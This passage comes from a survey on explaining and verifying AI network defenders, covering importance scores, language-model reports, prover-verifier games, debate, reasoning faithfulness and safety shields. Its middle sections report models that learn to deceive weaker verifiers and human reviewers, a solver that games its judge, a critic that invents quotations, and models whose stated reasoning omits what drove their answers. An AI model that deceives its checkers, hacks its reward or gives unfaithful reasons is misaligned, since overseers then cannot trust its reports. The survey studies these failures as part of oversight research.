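where *J*_RL is the ordinary reward. *L*_align is a penalty that grows when the features behind the response differ from the evidence in the explanation, and *C* is a score for "explanation confidence". Phan and Bauschert tested the defender on an enterprise testbed against scripted attacks. It stopped 89.6 per cent of attacks before they reached critical stages such as data theft, compared with 84.7 per cent for an earlier version without the two extra terms. Its F1 score for the stages of an attack, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.887 to 0.915.

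The evidence that the explanations improved is mixed. The new defender's explanations had a confidence score of 0.86, compared with 0.71 when Phan and Bauschert added explanations to the earlier defender after training. But the new defender earned a reward for raising that score. When they removed this reward, confidence fell to 0.74 while the F1 score barely changed, at 0.910. The confidence score is also partly high by construction, because one component, with a weight of 0.4, measures how much of the total importance lies in the highlighted part of the graph, and they chose that part to hold at least 90 per cent.

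Their fidelity score is better evidence because it is not part of the reward. It measures how much the system's confidence in its prediction falls when the researchers remove the highlighted items, and it rose from 0.62 to 0.79. The explanations also became shorter, using 31 per cent of the graph elements instead of 46. A defender that relies on fewer items is easier to check, but it may also be easier to fool because an attacker has fewer traces to hide.

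### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A critic could object that an explanation produced after training may be clear and convincing but wrong about the network. Guo and colleagues make this criticism of several rivals to their own method. Some explanation methods produce much the same explanation for any model. Others use "attention" weights, which are meant to show which parts of the input a model relies on but may not match what its later layers use.

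People who favour explanations reply that researchers can test them by experiment. Yu and colleagues took the step that each explanation method marked as most important, replaced the action there with a random one, finished the game, and recorded the change in reward. They then did the same at a randomly chosen step and divided the first change by the second. A ratio of 1 means the method did no better than picking a step at random.

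The results for CyberBattleSim networks with a random layout are sobering:

| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AIRS | 1.07 |
| Two best rivals | 1.03 |
| Five other rivals | 0.93 to 0.98 |

On networks with a random layout, AIRS did only 7 per cent better than chance, and most of its rivals did slightly worse than chance. AIRS had a much larger advantage on networks laid out as a chain and in a driving task. But a random layout seems closer to an organisation's network, and an analyst there would gain little from being shown the marked step first.

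A slower but more reliable method is to replace the action at each step in turn in a simulator and see what happens. Yu and colleagues reject this because it would take nearly six days to process 500 games of the driving task. But 500 games on the random networks took 13,525 seconds, which is under four hours, or about 27 seconds a game. An analyst investigating one serious incident could easily wait that long.

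Such tests show that a step mattered, but not why. Several explanations can fit the same behaviour, just as the two strategies fit the same SHAP scores. Cardiffuni's constant use of Remove may have been a harmless way to fill idle turns or a precaution against intruders the defender had failed to detect. Both explanations fit the counts, and explaining either one fluently would not make it more likely to be true.

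An expert can often tell such accounts apart by making a prediction and replaying a new case. If Remove was a precaution, Cardiffuni should have used it more on machines likely to have undetected intruders. If failed logins alone are enough to isolate a server, a replay without the odd traffic should show a probability of 55 per cent instead of 30. Such predictions also directly test whether the strategy is interpretable. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues tested whether security staff could make them with their methods.

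### What a sample of games can establish

Even with perfect explanations, experts see only some of the games a defender might play. If a fault appears in one game in 1,000, an expert who replays 20 randomly chosen games has a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. A set of 9,000 games would probably contain about nine examples, but software that counts events will report them only if somebody has thought to look for that kind of fault.

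If analysts search for the right fault and find it in none of 9,000 randomly chosen games, they can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about one game in 3,000. That figure applies only to games against the same attackers on the same network. An adaptive attacker that discovers the situation that triggers the fault can try to create it in every game, so the fault could then occur much more often.

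Supporters of this view can reply that staff need not choose games at random, but can replay past incidents, try unusual attacks such as a long period of inactivity, or concentrate on cases where the system is unsure. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, automate the last of these. They train one policy to counter threats and another to be cautious about intervening. Their system uses a score, based on how far the policies agree and how strong the evidence is, to determine when to refer a case to a person. On a dataset of network traffic from connected devices, it had a false-positive rate of 1.8 per cent, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three earlier methods. The weakness of any such filter is that nobody reviews the cases in which both policies are confident and wrong.

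A well-chosen sample therefore improves the chance of finding a fault, but it can't prove that there are none. Proving that a fault exists is much simpler, since one repeatable game is enough. Once Hammar and Stadler had watched their defender take action against ordinary clients, they knew it could do so, whatever its average score. After a repair, staff can run the recorded traffic through the new version to confirm that it leaves the clients alone, though they would have to replay other cases to find out whether the repair had made the defender slower to respond to real attacks.

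## The view that agents should justify their actions in words

With replays and importance scores, an analyst still has to work out what a defender was responding to. Some researchers would prefer software to give its reason in writing, for example that it isolated a laptop because the laptop ran a password-stealing script at 10:32 and logged in to the database server a minute later. An analyst can look up both events in the logs without knowing anything about neural networks. *COHORT* (2026) makes the case more generally, describing learned policies as opaque and hard to move between networks, and large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) as able to generate, criticise and explain actions.

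A language model can justify defensive actions in words either by reporting on the actions of a separate defender or by choosing the actions itself and stating its reasons. A model that only reports leaves the learned strategy and its performance unchanged, but it has only the information that the rest of the system passes to it. A model that chooses the actions must both defend the network well and explain its choices.

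### Reports on another agent's actions

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, added a reporting model to DeepXplain, the defender that earned a reward for its explanations during training. It works as follows:

1. After an action, the system collects the defender's estimate of the attack's stage, the action, the highlighted part of the activity graph, the key times, and the rationale from the explanation method.
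2. It converts these into text fields, and a language model writes a short report from them, with instructions to add nothing unsupported.
3. Software splits the report into single claims and looks for each one in the collected evidence.
4. If the evidence supports fewer than 80 per cent of the claims, the language model writes the report again.

In the worked example, an attacker steals passwords from a workstation and uses them to run commands on a database server. The defender estimates a 78 per cent probability that the attacker is moving between machines, and it isolates a network interface. The evidence includes the script, the remote-command tool and two exact times. The report scores 0.83 and passes, although about one claim in six has no support. Since the software already checks every claim against the evidence, it could mark the unsupported ones, which would help an analyst more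 than the overall score.

Phan and colleagues compared four ways of writing reports about scripted attacks on a testbed:

| Method | Claims with support | Rate of invented events | Length in tokens (word fragments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% | 130 |
| Fixed template | 72% | 5.2% | 120 |
| Language model alone | 68% | 21.4% | 180 |
| Language model told to reason first | 75% | 15.8% | 200 |

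The template copies its fields straight from the evidence, so it is odd that 28 per cent of its claims were scored as unsupported. The matching software may mark down unfamiliar wording as well as false claims, in which case some of DeepFaith's lead comes from phrasing. The template's clearer weakness is that it left out critical evidence at a rate of 22.5 per cent.

A more serious limit is that the "evidence" is the defender's own output. If the defender misjudges the stage of the attack, a report that repeats the mistake still gets full marks. The rationale comes from DeepXplain's explanation method, so the report also inherits any faults in that method. An analyst can check in the logs that the script ran at 10:32, but the logs don't show whether the defender acted because of it. Phan and colleagues did not test the reports on security staff.

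### Defenders that state their own reasons

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* describes a trial in the fourth CAGE Challenge, where five defenders each guard part of a network. At every step, software described the situation to a language model in text, and the model returned an action and a reason. A team running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored an average of −2,547 against a range of scripted attackers, while a team of learned policies averaged −493. The language models were at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately did not tell them how the scoring worked. They also date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so the size of the gap is out of date.

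The language-model team took 104 times as long as the learned team. That still works out to one or two seconds per decision, which would be fast enough for a defender that acts every 30 seconds, as in the stopping game.

The researchers also read the reasons that a stronger model, o3-mini, gave for its actions in one 500-step game. Most made sense, such as those for placing decoys in quiet periods or removing suspicious processes after a warning from another defender. But the model sometimes attributed a warning to the wrong defender or changed the meaning of an action. In an earlier trial without definitions, a model took "Remove" to mean disconnecting a machine rather than ending malicious processes. These mistakes are good evidence for the view, because an analyst could catch all of them by comparing the reason with the message log or the manual. If a policy network had misread the same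 message, the analyst would have seen only a strange action.

Later systems perform better, though on a different kind of test, using recorded incidents in which the attacker cannot adapt to the response. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, trained a fairly small model on 68,000 examples of incidents with responses and written reasoning. On logs from 25 incidents, recovery took up to 22 per cent fewer steps with its plans than with those of much larger general models. It did about as well as PPO policies trained separately for each incident. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports a 23 per cent improvement over general models with a similar approach. An operator can judge the actions in these plans. The reference plan for one ransomware incident, for instance, is to unplug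 the infected server first, and to copy its disk for evidence before wiping it.

To filter out useless actions, the model generates three candidates, predicts how recovery would go after each, and picks the one with the shortest predicted recovery. Hammar and colleagues prove that this picks a useful action, if there is one among the three, provided that the predictions are accurate enough. The required accuracy is high. For example, if recovery never takes more than ten steps on average, in reality or in the predictions, and every useful action saves at least one step, the predicted probabilities must differ from the true ones by less than 0.005 in total, out of a maximum of 2. The filter may still work well with less accurate predictions, but this isn't guaranteed.

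One definition of a "hallucinated" action covers only actions that leave the expected recovery time unchanged, so it leaves out actions that make recovery slower. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a better definition, which covers any action that does not shorten the expected recovery time.

An analyst who has checked such a defender's reasoning once can't assume that it will reason the same way next time. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) compared language models' security decisions with the solutions of a game-theoretic model. The decisions often matched those solutions, but small changes to the problem's presentation could alter the decisions significantly. A new alert format might therefore change a defender's behaviour.

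Some researchers use a language model only to improve a learned policy. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) had one recommend actions during training in the first two CAGE Challenges, and gave the learning defender a tiny bonus for following the advice. In the second challenge, the trained defender scored an average of −17.9 against the direct attacker and −28.6 against the exploring one, compared with −21.5 and −30.4 for ordinary PPO. They discard the language model after training because it is slow and would add risks on a live network. The organisation therefore gets a better defender but no stated reasons for its actions. The saved advice would not explain them either, because the defender could always ignore it.

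### Training a model to write what a weaker one can check

None of these systems learned to make its reasons easy to check. Self-play can train a model to do that, if one player's goal is to convince a checker and another's is to fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this on school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. Each round goes as follows:

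1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round from fresh copies of both models.

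The stored solutions serve the same purpose as the pool of past opponents in Hammar and Stadler's 2020 work. They stop the verifier from adapting only to the latest tricks.

Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions, allowing 45 seconds for each. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to judge. After the prover-verifier game, the helpful solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's and much more often correct. However, the prover solved only about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only on correctness. The sneaky solutions also seem to have become harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. An organisation that trained a defender this way would also have a model that had practised deceiving its reviewers.

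Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, removed the loss of accuracy by first training a solver for correctness alone, then using the game to train a translator that rewrites the solver's work without changing its answer. The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right and the translator 56.9, while a prover trained in the ordinary way got 22.3. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. This approach is attractive for network defence because a translator could in principle be added to an existing learned defender, as DeepFaith is, without changing its actions.

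### Debate before a judge

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win can help the judge. The debaters answered questions about a short story that the judge could read only in quotations. In training, the model debated a copy of itself. At each of its turns, the side in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Each speech was scored by the judge's confidence at the end, and training made the better-scoring speech more likely.

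This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not raise it. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate, 75 per cent after reading two advisers who never saw each other's arguments, and 68 per cent after reading one. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

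*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models and harder mathematics. One model learned to play both a solver and a critic who argues that the solution is wrong. If the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and stayed close to its peak. So this kind of self-play improved accuracy, whereas the original prover-verifier game had reduced it.

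The researchers also had to limit how much the critic could write, because without a limit it won almost every game by writing at great length. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge accepted them as real. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them.

Those judges were all language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar questions about science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single adviser gave no improvement. The questions had two possible answers, so 57.6 per cent is only about 8 points above chance. When the researchers combined several people's judgements in a weighted vote, accuracy reached 65.3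 per cent. The debaters had not trained by self-play, and the judges were not experts. An experienced analyst might gain less because, according to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Nobody appears to have applied prover-verifier games or trained debate to network defence. A simulator would be a natural place to start, because it records which machines the attacker controls and could settle a dispute about whether a payroll server is compromised. A dispute about whether isolating the server was the best response would be much harder to settle.

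Mixed strategies would also cause a problem. In the two-server game, a debater could always make a better case for protecting the database server tonight, because it is worth more. A defender that had to win that debate every night would never protect the print server, and an attacker could exploit that. The debate would have to be about the probability of protecting each server instead of one night's choice.

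### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The main objection is that a language model can give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews the early tests. In one, researchers added a hint to the question that pointed to a wrong answer, and models gave that answer without mentioning the hint. In others, researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the reasoning. The results varied by model and task.

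*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that newer models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, are generally more faithful than older ones but not entirely faithful. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a model can look faithful in such tests while leaving key factors out of its reasoning, and how often this happens varies sharply between model families. An organisation would therefore have to test the model it planned to use.

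*Position* (2026) describes a test that would suit a defender. The tester changes the factors that the model cited as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For example, a defender might cite failed logins as the decisive reason for isolating a laptop. If it still isolates the laptop in a replay without the failed logins, they were not decisive.

The objection still applies to training by debate or prover-verifier games, because both reward text that convinces a judge, whether or not it describes the model's actual reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues accept this, but they distinguish explaining how a model reached its answer from making the answer easy to check, and argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. On this view, if analysts can confirm from the logs that the laptop ran a password-stealing script, isolating it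 was justified even if the defender was reacting to something else.

That reply works for an incident handler who approves each action before it takes effect. It is much weaker for someone who wants to leave the defender running unsupervised, because predicting its later actions requires knowing what really causes them. Even the handler may receive a report that makes only true claims but omits that the script was part of a security test the organisation had scheduled for that morning. Checking each claim would not reveal the omission. A critic with access to the test schedule might point it out, but the handler would have to check the critic's claims too.

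## The view that behaviour should be proved safe, whether or not it is understood

A hospital that filters its defender's commands can prove that the defender never isolates the patient-records server, however the defender chooses its actions. Researchers who favour proof want the same assurance for more complicated rules. Some try to prove properties of the trained neural network. Others leave the neural network alone and use a model of the computer network to calculate which actions the defender may choose from. Both methods produce a certificate, a proof that a stated property holds in a stated model.

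### Proofs about a trained network

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call a property "step-wise" if it concerns a single decision. Such a property consists of a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and it holds if no input in the region produces a forbidden output.

Consider a tiny defender with two sensor readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It gives the action "wait" a fixed score of 0.5 and gives "block" the score

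$$\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)$$

It then takes the action with the higher score. An administrator wants to be sure that it never blocks traffic while both readings are at most 0.6. The readings then add up to at most 1.2, so "block" scores at most 0.2 and the defender always waits. If the readings can go up to 0.9, the property fails, because two readings of 0.9 give "block" a score of 0.8 and the defender blocks.

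A trained network contains hundreds or thousands of such max functions, so people need software to check it. A satisfiability solver searches for an input that breaks the property, treating each max function as two cases. In the example, if the readings add up to at most 1, "block" scores 0. If they add up to more than 1, "block" wins only if the total is above 1.5, which two readings of at most 0.6 cannot reach. Neither case breaks the property, so it holds. Thirty max functions can produce more than a billion combinations of cases, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the size of the network. The solver's great advantage is that when a property fails, it returns an input that breaks the property.

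Bound propagation is usually faster. It calculates a range for each quantity in turn: the sum lies between 0 and 1.2, so the score for "block" lies between 0 and 0.2. However, it doesn't account for how the quantities are related. Suppose "wait" scores *x*₁ instead of 0.5, and readings can go up to 0.9. "Block" can never score higher than "wait", because *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 is always at least 0.1 below *x*₁. But the calculated ranges, 0 to 0.8 for "block" and 0 to 0.9 for "wait", overlap, so the result is inconclusive. The usual solution is to split the inputs. If the software divides the range of *x*₁ into nine equal pieces, the highest score for "block" in each piece is no higher than the lowest score for "wait", which proves the property. Splitting ten inputs this way would give about 3.5 billion combinations.

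Some methods find all the inputs that break a property, which shows an engineer where the faults are, but this is harder still. Marzari and colleagues report tests on an aircraft collision-avoidance policy in which an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.8 per cent of the failing region in 12.8 seconds.

Other methods give only a probability. If each reading in the original example is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.9, the defender blocks about 5.6 per cent of the time. That figure is useful if the concern is noisy sensors, but much less useful against an attacker who can choose the inputs.

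### When the defender randomises

The proof for readings up to 0.6 assumes that the defender always takes the action with the higher score. Policy networks trained with PPO normally convert the scores *z* into probabilities with a formula called softmax, and then choose at random:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

If "wait" scores 0.5 and "block" scores between 0 and 0.2, the defender would block traffic with a probability of 38 to 43 per cent, even though the administrator would have a valid proof that "block" never has the higher score.

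A larger gap between the scores helps, but softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. If "wait" always scores 10 points more than "block", the chance of blocking is about 1 in 22,000 at each step. A defender that acts every 30 seconds would still have a 12 per cent chance of blocking at least once a day.

Masking removes this risk without making the defender predictable. The software sets the probability of a forbidden action to zero and divides all the probability among the allowed actions. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview in the *Communications of the ACM*, PPO has masked versions that take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input.

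### Properties that take several steps to break

Proving that each step is safe on its own does not rule out harm that builds up over several steps. A defender might never isolate a database and its backup in the same step, yet isolate the database on Monday and the backup on Tuesday. To rule this out, researchers have to analyse the defender together with a model of the computer network, calculating step by step every situation that could follow from the starting point. They usually have to approximate, and they err on the side of caution by including some situations that could not occur. This excess grows with each step, so the analysis may eventually produce false alarms.

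Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). A program then has to track both the state of the network and how far events have gone towards breaking the rule, which can make the calculation exponentially larger.

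Defenders trained through self-play are among the hardest to prove safe. Many of them need memory of past alerts, and Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory as an open problem. They also give a formal definition for teams of cooperating agents, but say that strategic opponents would fundamentally change both what a proof means and how feasible it is.

### Proofs about intrusion detectors

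In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) proved properties of neural networks that label traffic as harmless or malicious. These networks don't choose a response, so verifying them is simpler than verifying a defender, but the work shows what proof involves in practice.

One of their rules concerns Nmap, a tool that scans for open ports. The detector must label a connection malicious if it quickly follows another between the same two addresses and its first three packets are close to Nmap's usual sizes. None of the rules held after ordinary training, so the researchers generated examples that broke them, added these to the training data, and retrained the detectors until the rules held. This also made the detectors better at recognising attacks in datasets they had not trained on.

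Coverage was harder to achieve. A rule that covers every combination of directions (incoming or outgoing) for ten packets takes 1,024 checks. In one case Flood and colleagues kept only four combinations, which reduced the checks to 16 but covered only about 60 per cent of the malicious training traffic. The proof would not cover an attacker whose packets followed another pattern.

The software that produces the proof can also be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined programs that certify that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's answer. They showed that earlier programs could issue false certificates, which someone could exploit. They then wrote a certifier and proved that its code was correct. An auditor should therefore ask how the proof software was checked, as well as what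 it has proved.

### Safety games and shields

A shield avoids most of these difficulties because the proof does not involve the neural network. The shield is a table or filter that permits only actions after which the defender can still keep a safety rule. Researchers build one by treating the defence as a safety game, which the attacker wins if the defender ever breaks the rule.

Suppose a small network has a gateway and a server. The attacker can take the gateway from outside, and can take the server only while it holds the gateway. On each turn the attacker may take one host, and then the defender may restore one. The rule is that the attacker must never take the server. A computer finds the losing positions by working backwards:

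1. It marks every position in which the attacker has the server as losing.
2. It adds every position in which the attacker is to move and at least one move leads to a losing position. If the attacker holds the gateway and has the next move, it can take the server, so this position is losing.
3. It adds every position in which the defender is to move and every move leads to a losing position. If the attacker holds the gateway and the defender has the next move, doing nothing loses but restoring the gateway does not, so this position is still safe.
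4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing to add. Here it stops at once. From a clean gateway, the most the attacker can do is take the gateway, and the defender can then restore it.

The shield therefore requires the defender to restore the gateway at once if the attacker holds it, and allows any action if the gateway is clean. The guarantee holds for any defender that uses the shield, against every attacker that obeys the rules of the game.

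The answer changes completely if the attacker can move twice per turn:

| Position | One attacker move per turn | Two attacker moves per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker holds the gateway, attacker to move | Losing | Losing |
| Gateway clean, attacker to move | Safe | Losing |
| Attacker holds the gateway, defender to move | Safe if the defender restores it | Losing |
| Gateway clean, defender to move | Safe | Losing |

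The attacker can now take the gateway and the server in a single turn, so there is no defence for training to find. An organisation can use this result to work out which changes to its network would help. Putting more machines in a line between the gateway and the server would only delay the loss, because the attacker would take two hosts for each one the defender restored. If there were one machine in between and the defender could restore two hosts per turn, it could clean both the gateway and that machine before the attacker reached the server.

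A defence that is safe in this sense can still disrupt service. An attacker who takes the gateway every turn can force the defender to restore it every turn. The server stays safe, but the gateway may be out of use for much of the day.

Safety games also set a severe standard, because any possible loss counts as a defeat, however unlikely. Suppose the defender in the two-server game must never lose a server. No defence can guarantee this, because the attacker could guess right. A defender that tosses a coin and the equilibrium defender therefore both fail, although the coin-tosser's worst-case expected loss is twice as large.

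Probabilistic shields are less strict, permitting an action if the risk of breaking the rule within a set number of steps is below a limit, assuming that the defender acts as safely as possible afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a defender can take an acceptable risk at every step and still exceed the limit overall. For example, if the limit is 10 per cent and each day's delay in patching carries a risk of 8 per cent, the shield would permit the delay every day, but the total risk after four days would be about 28 per cent.

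### Five certified networks

In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) applied this method to a model network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker starts on the gateway and can spread along links between hosts or destroy a host it has already compromised. The defender can monitor, isolate, reconnect or repair hosts.

The defender and the attacker have separate rules. The defender must never let the database and the backup be compromised or destroyed at the same time, and must keep at least three of the five hosts running. The attacker may choose "destroy" at most twice. Because the rules are separate, an analyst can change what the organisation requires without changing what it assumes about the attacker, or the reverse. The computer starts the backward search from positions that break the defender's rule, and ignores any move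 that breaks the attacker's.

The game has 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 already break the defender's rule. In the original network, the defender could keep to the rule from 23,730 of the other 50,000, including the starting position. Hsain and Almuhammadi then tried four variations, and all five versions were defensible.

To see how well the defence would work, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other, with a shield that kept the defender within its rule and the attacker within its limit. They made ten training runs for each version and measured the average share of hosts that were clean:

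| Version | Safe positions | Defender actions the shield permits, on average | Hosts clean under learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, 6 links | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| Almost fully connected, 13 links | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| Unlimited use of "destroy" | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts need to keep running | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| Link from gateway to workstation removed | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

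The network with 13 links and the network with one link removed have almost the same number of safe positions, and their shields are about equally restrictive. The defender never broke its rule in either, but it kept about four out of five hosts clean in the network with fewer links and only about one out of five in the other. The extra links make little difference to whether the defender can respond in time to save the database or its backup, but they let the attacker spread much faster through the rest of the network.

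So a certificate can be correct and still give very little information about how good a defence is. An organisation that cares about the other hosts could add a rule that at least three must always be clean, and check whether any defence could satisfy it. The comparison also shows the value of removing the link from the gateway to the workstation, which represents a forgotten remote-access setting in the model. Removing it raised the share of clean hosts from 53.9 to 80.7 per cent, an improvement barely reflected in the safety proof.

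The percentages are less certain than the proofs. Both players were still making about one move in ten at random when Hsain and Almuhammadi took their measurements, so the figures do not describe best play. The results also changed during training. In the version with unlimited destruction, the defender at first kept more than 75 per cent of hosts clean, but after about 1,770 of the 3,000 training episodes its share fell below that in the original version and stayed there. Someone who stopped training after 1,000 episodes would have concluded that a more powerful attacker was easier to resist. But the gap between 22.7 and 80.7 per cent is far too large for such effects to explain easily, and the ten runs for each version gave similar results.

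### Who writes the rule?

A proof shows only that behaviour satisfies the rule as written. Hsain and Almuhammadi's rule lets an attacker hold the database indefinitely as long as the backup is safe. A security manager worried about stolen customer records would find that unacceptable, and could see the problem from a one-sentence statement of the rule. The table shows another danger, that a rule can make more positions count as safe by demanding less of the defender. Requiring only two running hosts instead of three gives the largest number of safe positions.

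Rules in temporal logic are harder to read. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of common misconceptions, points out that a rule can pass automatic checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. Manganaris and colleagues' survey appears to contain an example. They want a robot never to visit a conference room while it is busy, which in temporal logic is

$$\Box\,(\text{busy}\Rightarrow\neg\,\text{in the room})$$

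where □ means "always". They print it without the brackets. By the usual convention, □ then applies only to "busy", and the formula means that if the room is busy for ever, the robot is not in it at the start. A robot that later walked in on a meeting would not break that rule. This is probably only a slip, but a computer would enforce the formula exactly as printed.

People who work with these logics may overestimate how readable they are. *STL* (2023) tested whether people, some with no training in formal methods, could judge what a system would do from its temporal-logic rules. It found that the rules are not inherently easy to interpret, and that the experts who took part were overconfident.

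Supporters of proof can reply that software helps to find mistakes in a rule. Flood and colleagues checked whether each example that broke a rule could really happen. A rule about harmless traffic might fail, for instance, because the detector labels a connection with a negative duration as malicious. No such connection exists, so the rule needs correcting, not the detector. Some of their rules took more than 40 rounds of correction. This process works best for rules that are too broad. A rule that is too weak may pass the first time, without producing a counterexample that would reveal the mistake.

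The shield can also be hard to read. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built one for a simulated car on a three-lane road, whose table had 232,216 entries. A single decision tree for the same shield had 555 nodes. They instead used a 57-node tree to show how dangerous a situation is and, on request, smaller trees averaging about 45 nodes to show which actions the shield allows there. If an operator asks why the shield forbids an action, the system shows how that action could lead to an accident. For the gateway, it would only need to show that if the defender waits, the attacker can take the server on its next turn. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on people.

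An operator whose defender keeps restoring the gateway during working hours will want to know whether the shield is preventing an attack or enforcing a badly written rule, though someone who wants only the guarantee may not care.

### What the model leaves out

The gateway shield requires the defender to know whether the attacker holds the gateway, but real defenders have only alerts. If the defender notices 95 per cent of takeovers in time, the attacker has a better than even chance of reaching the server within 14 attempts. A shield can allow for hidden information by permitting only actions that are safe in every situation the defender cannot rule out. In this game, a defender that could not see takeovers at all would have to restore the gateway every turn, even if no one had attacked it.

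Hsain and Almuhammadi assume that both players see everything. This fits badly with their own model, in which a "compromised" host is one the attacker can access without the defender knowing. The defender in their game can still isolate that host at once, because its strategy receives the host's true status. Their certificates therefore apply to a defender with perfect intrusion detection.

They also assume that every action works. If restoring a host sometimes leaves the intruder in place, the gateway shield no longer gives an absolute guarantee, and an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. A probabilistic shield could allow for this if someone can estimate the failure rate.

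*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes stating such assumptions explicitly, watching for events that violate them, and repairing the rules and rebuilding the shield when one occurs. This should work well when a violation does little immediate harm. In the gateway game, however, the first clear sign that the attacker can move twice in a turn might be the loss of the server.

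The other obstacle is the size of the model. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's model, every extra host multiplies the number of positions by five. Ten hosts would give about 470 million positions, and 13, the number in the second CAGE Challenge, about 59 billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, which suggests a limit of about a dozen hosts for a model this detailed. Researchers can model larger networks by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety. For example, a printer may not need five possible states if nobody can use it to reach the database, but someone has to make sure of that first.

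### What a shield does to performance

A shield can help a defender learn, because the defender doesn't have to discover every disaster for itself. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated delivery drone had to avoid a second drone that was trying to hit it. With a shield, the delivery drone never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time it took without one, though the unshielded drone eventually earned similar rewards. But an agent can score well and still be unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an unshielded agent in a different task that reached a reasonable score but broke its safety rule throughout training.

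A very strict shield can lower performance. In another drone experiment, where wind could push the drone into a building, a shield that allowed no risk made the drone take the longest route and earn a lower final reward. Shields that allowed a risk of 3 or 5 per cent produced faster learning and higher rewards than the strict shield or no shield. An organisation might also do better if it accepted a small, known risk to an ordinary workstation and kept the absolute rule for its database.

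Organisations rarely want a defender to learn by trial and error on a live network, so they may prefer to train it on recorded data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in that setting. With a shield, the average result in the worst 1 per cent of cases was better than the overall average without one. But with small datasets, the shielded agents were safe but so cautious that they earned very little reward.

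A shield also needs rebuilding when the model changes. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's reward dropped when the researchers first updated the shield, after about 1,000 episodes, and recovered as the agent adapted. A network defender might also perform worse for a while each time the organisation changes its systems.

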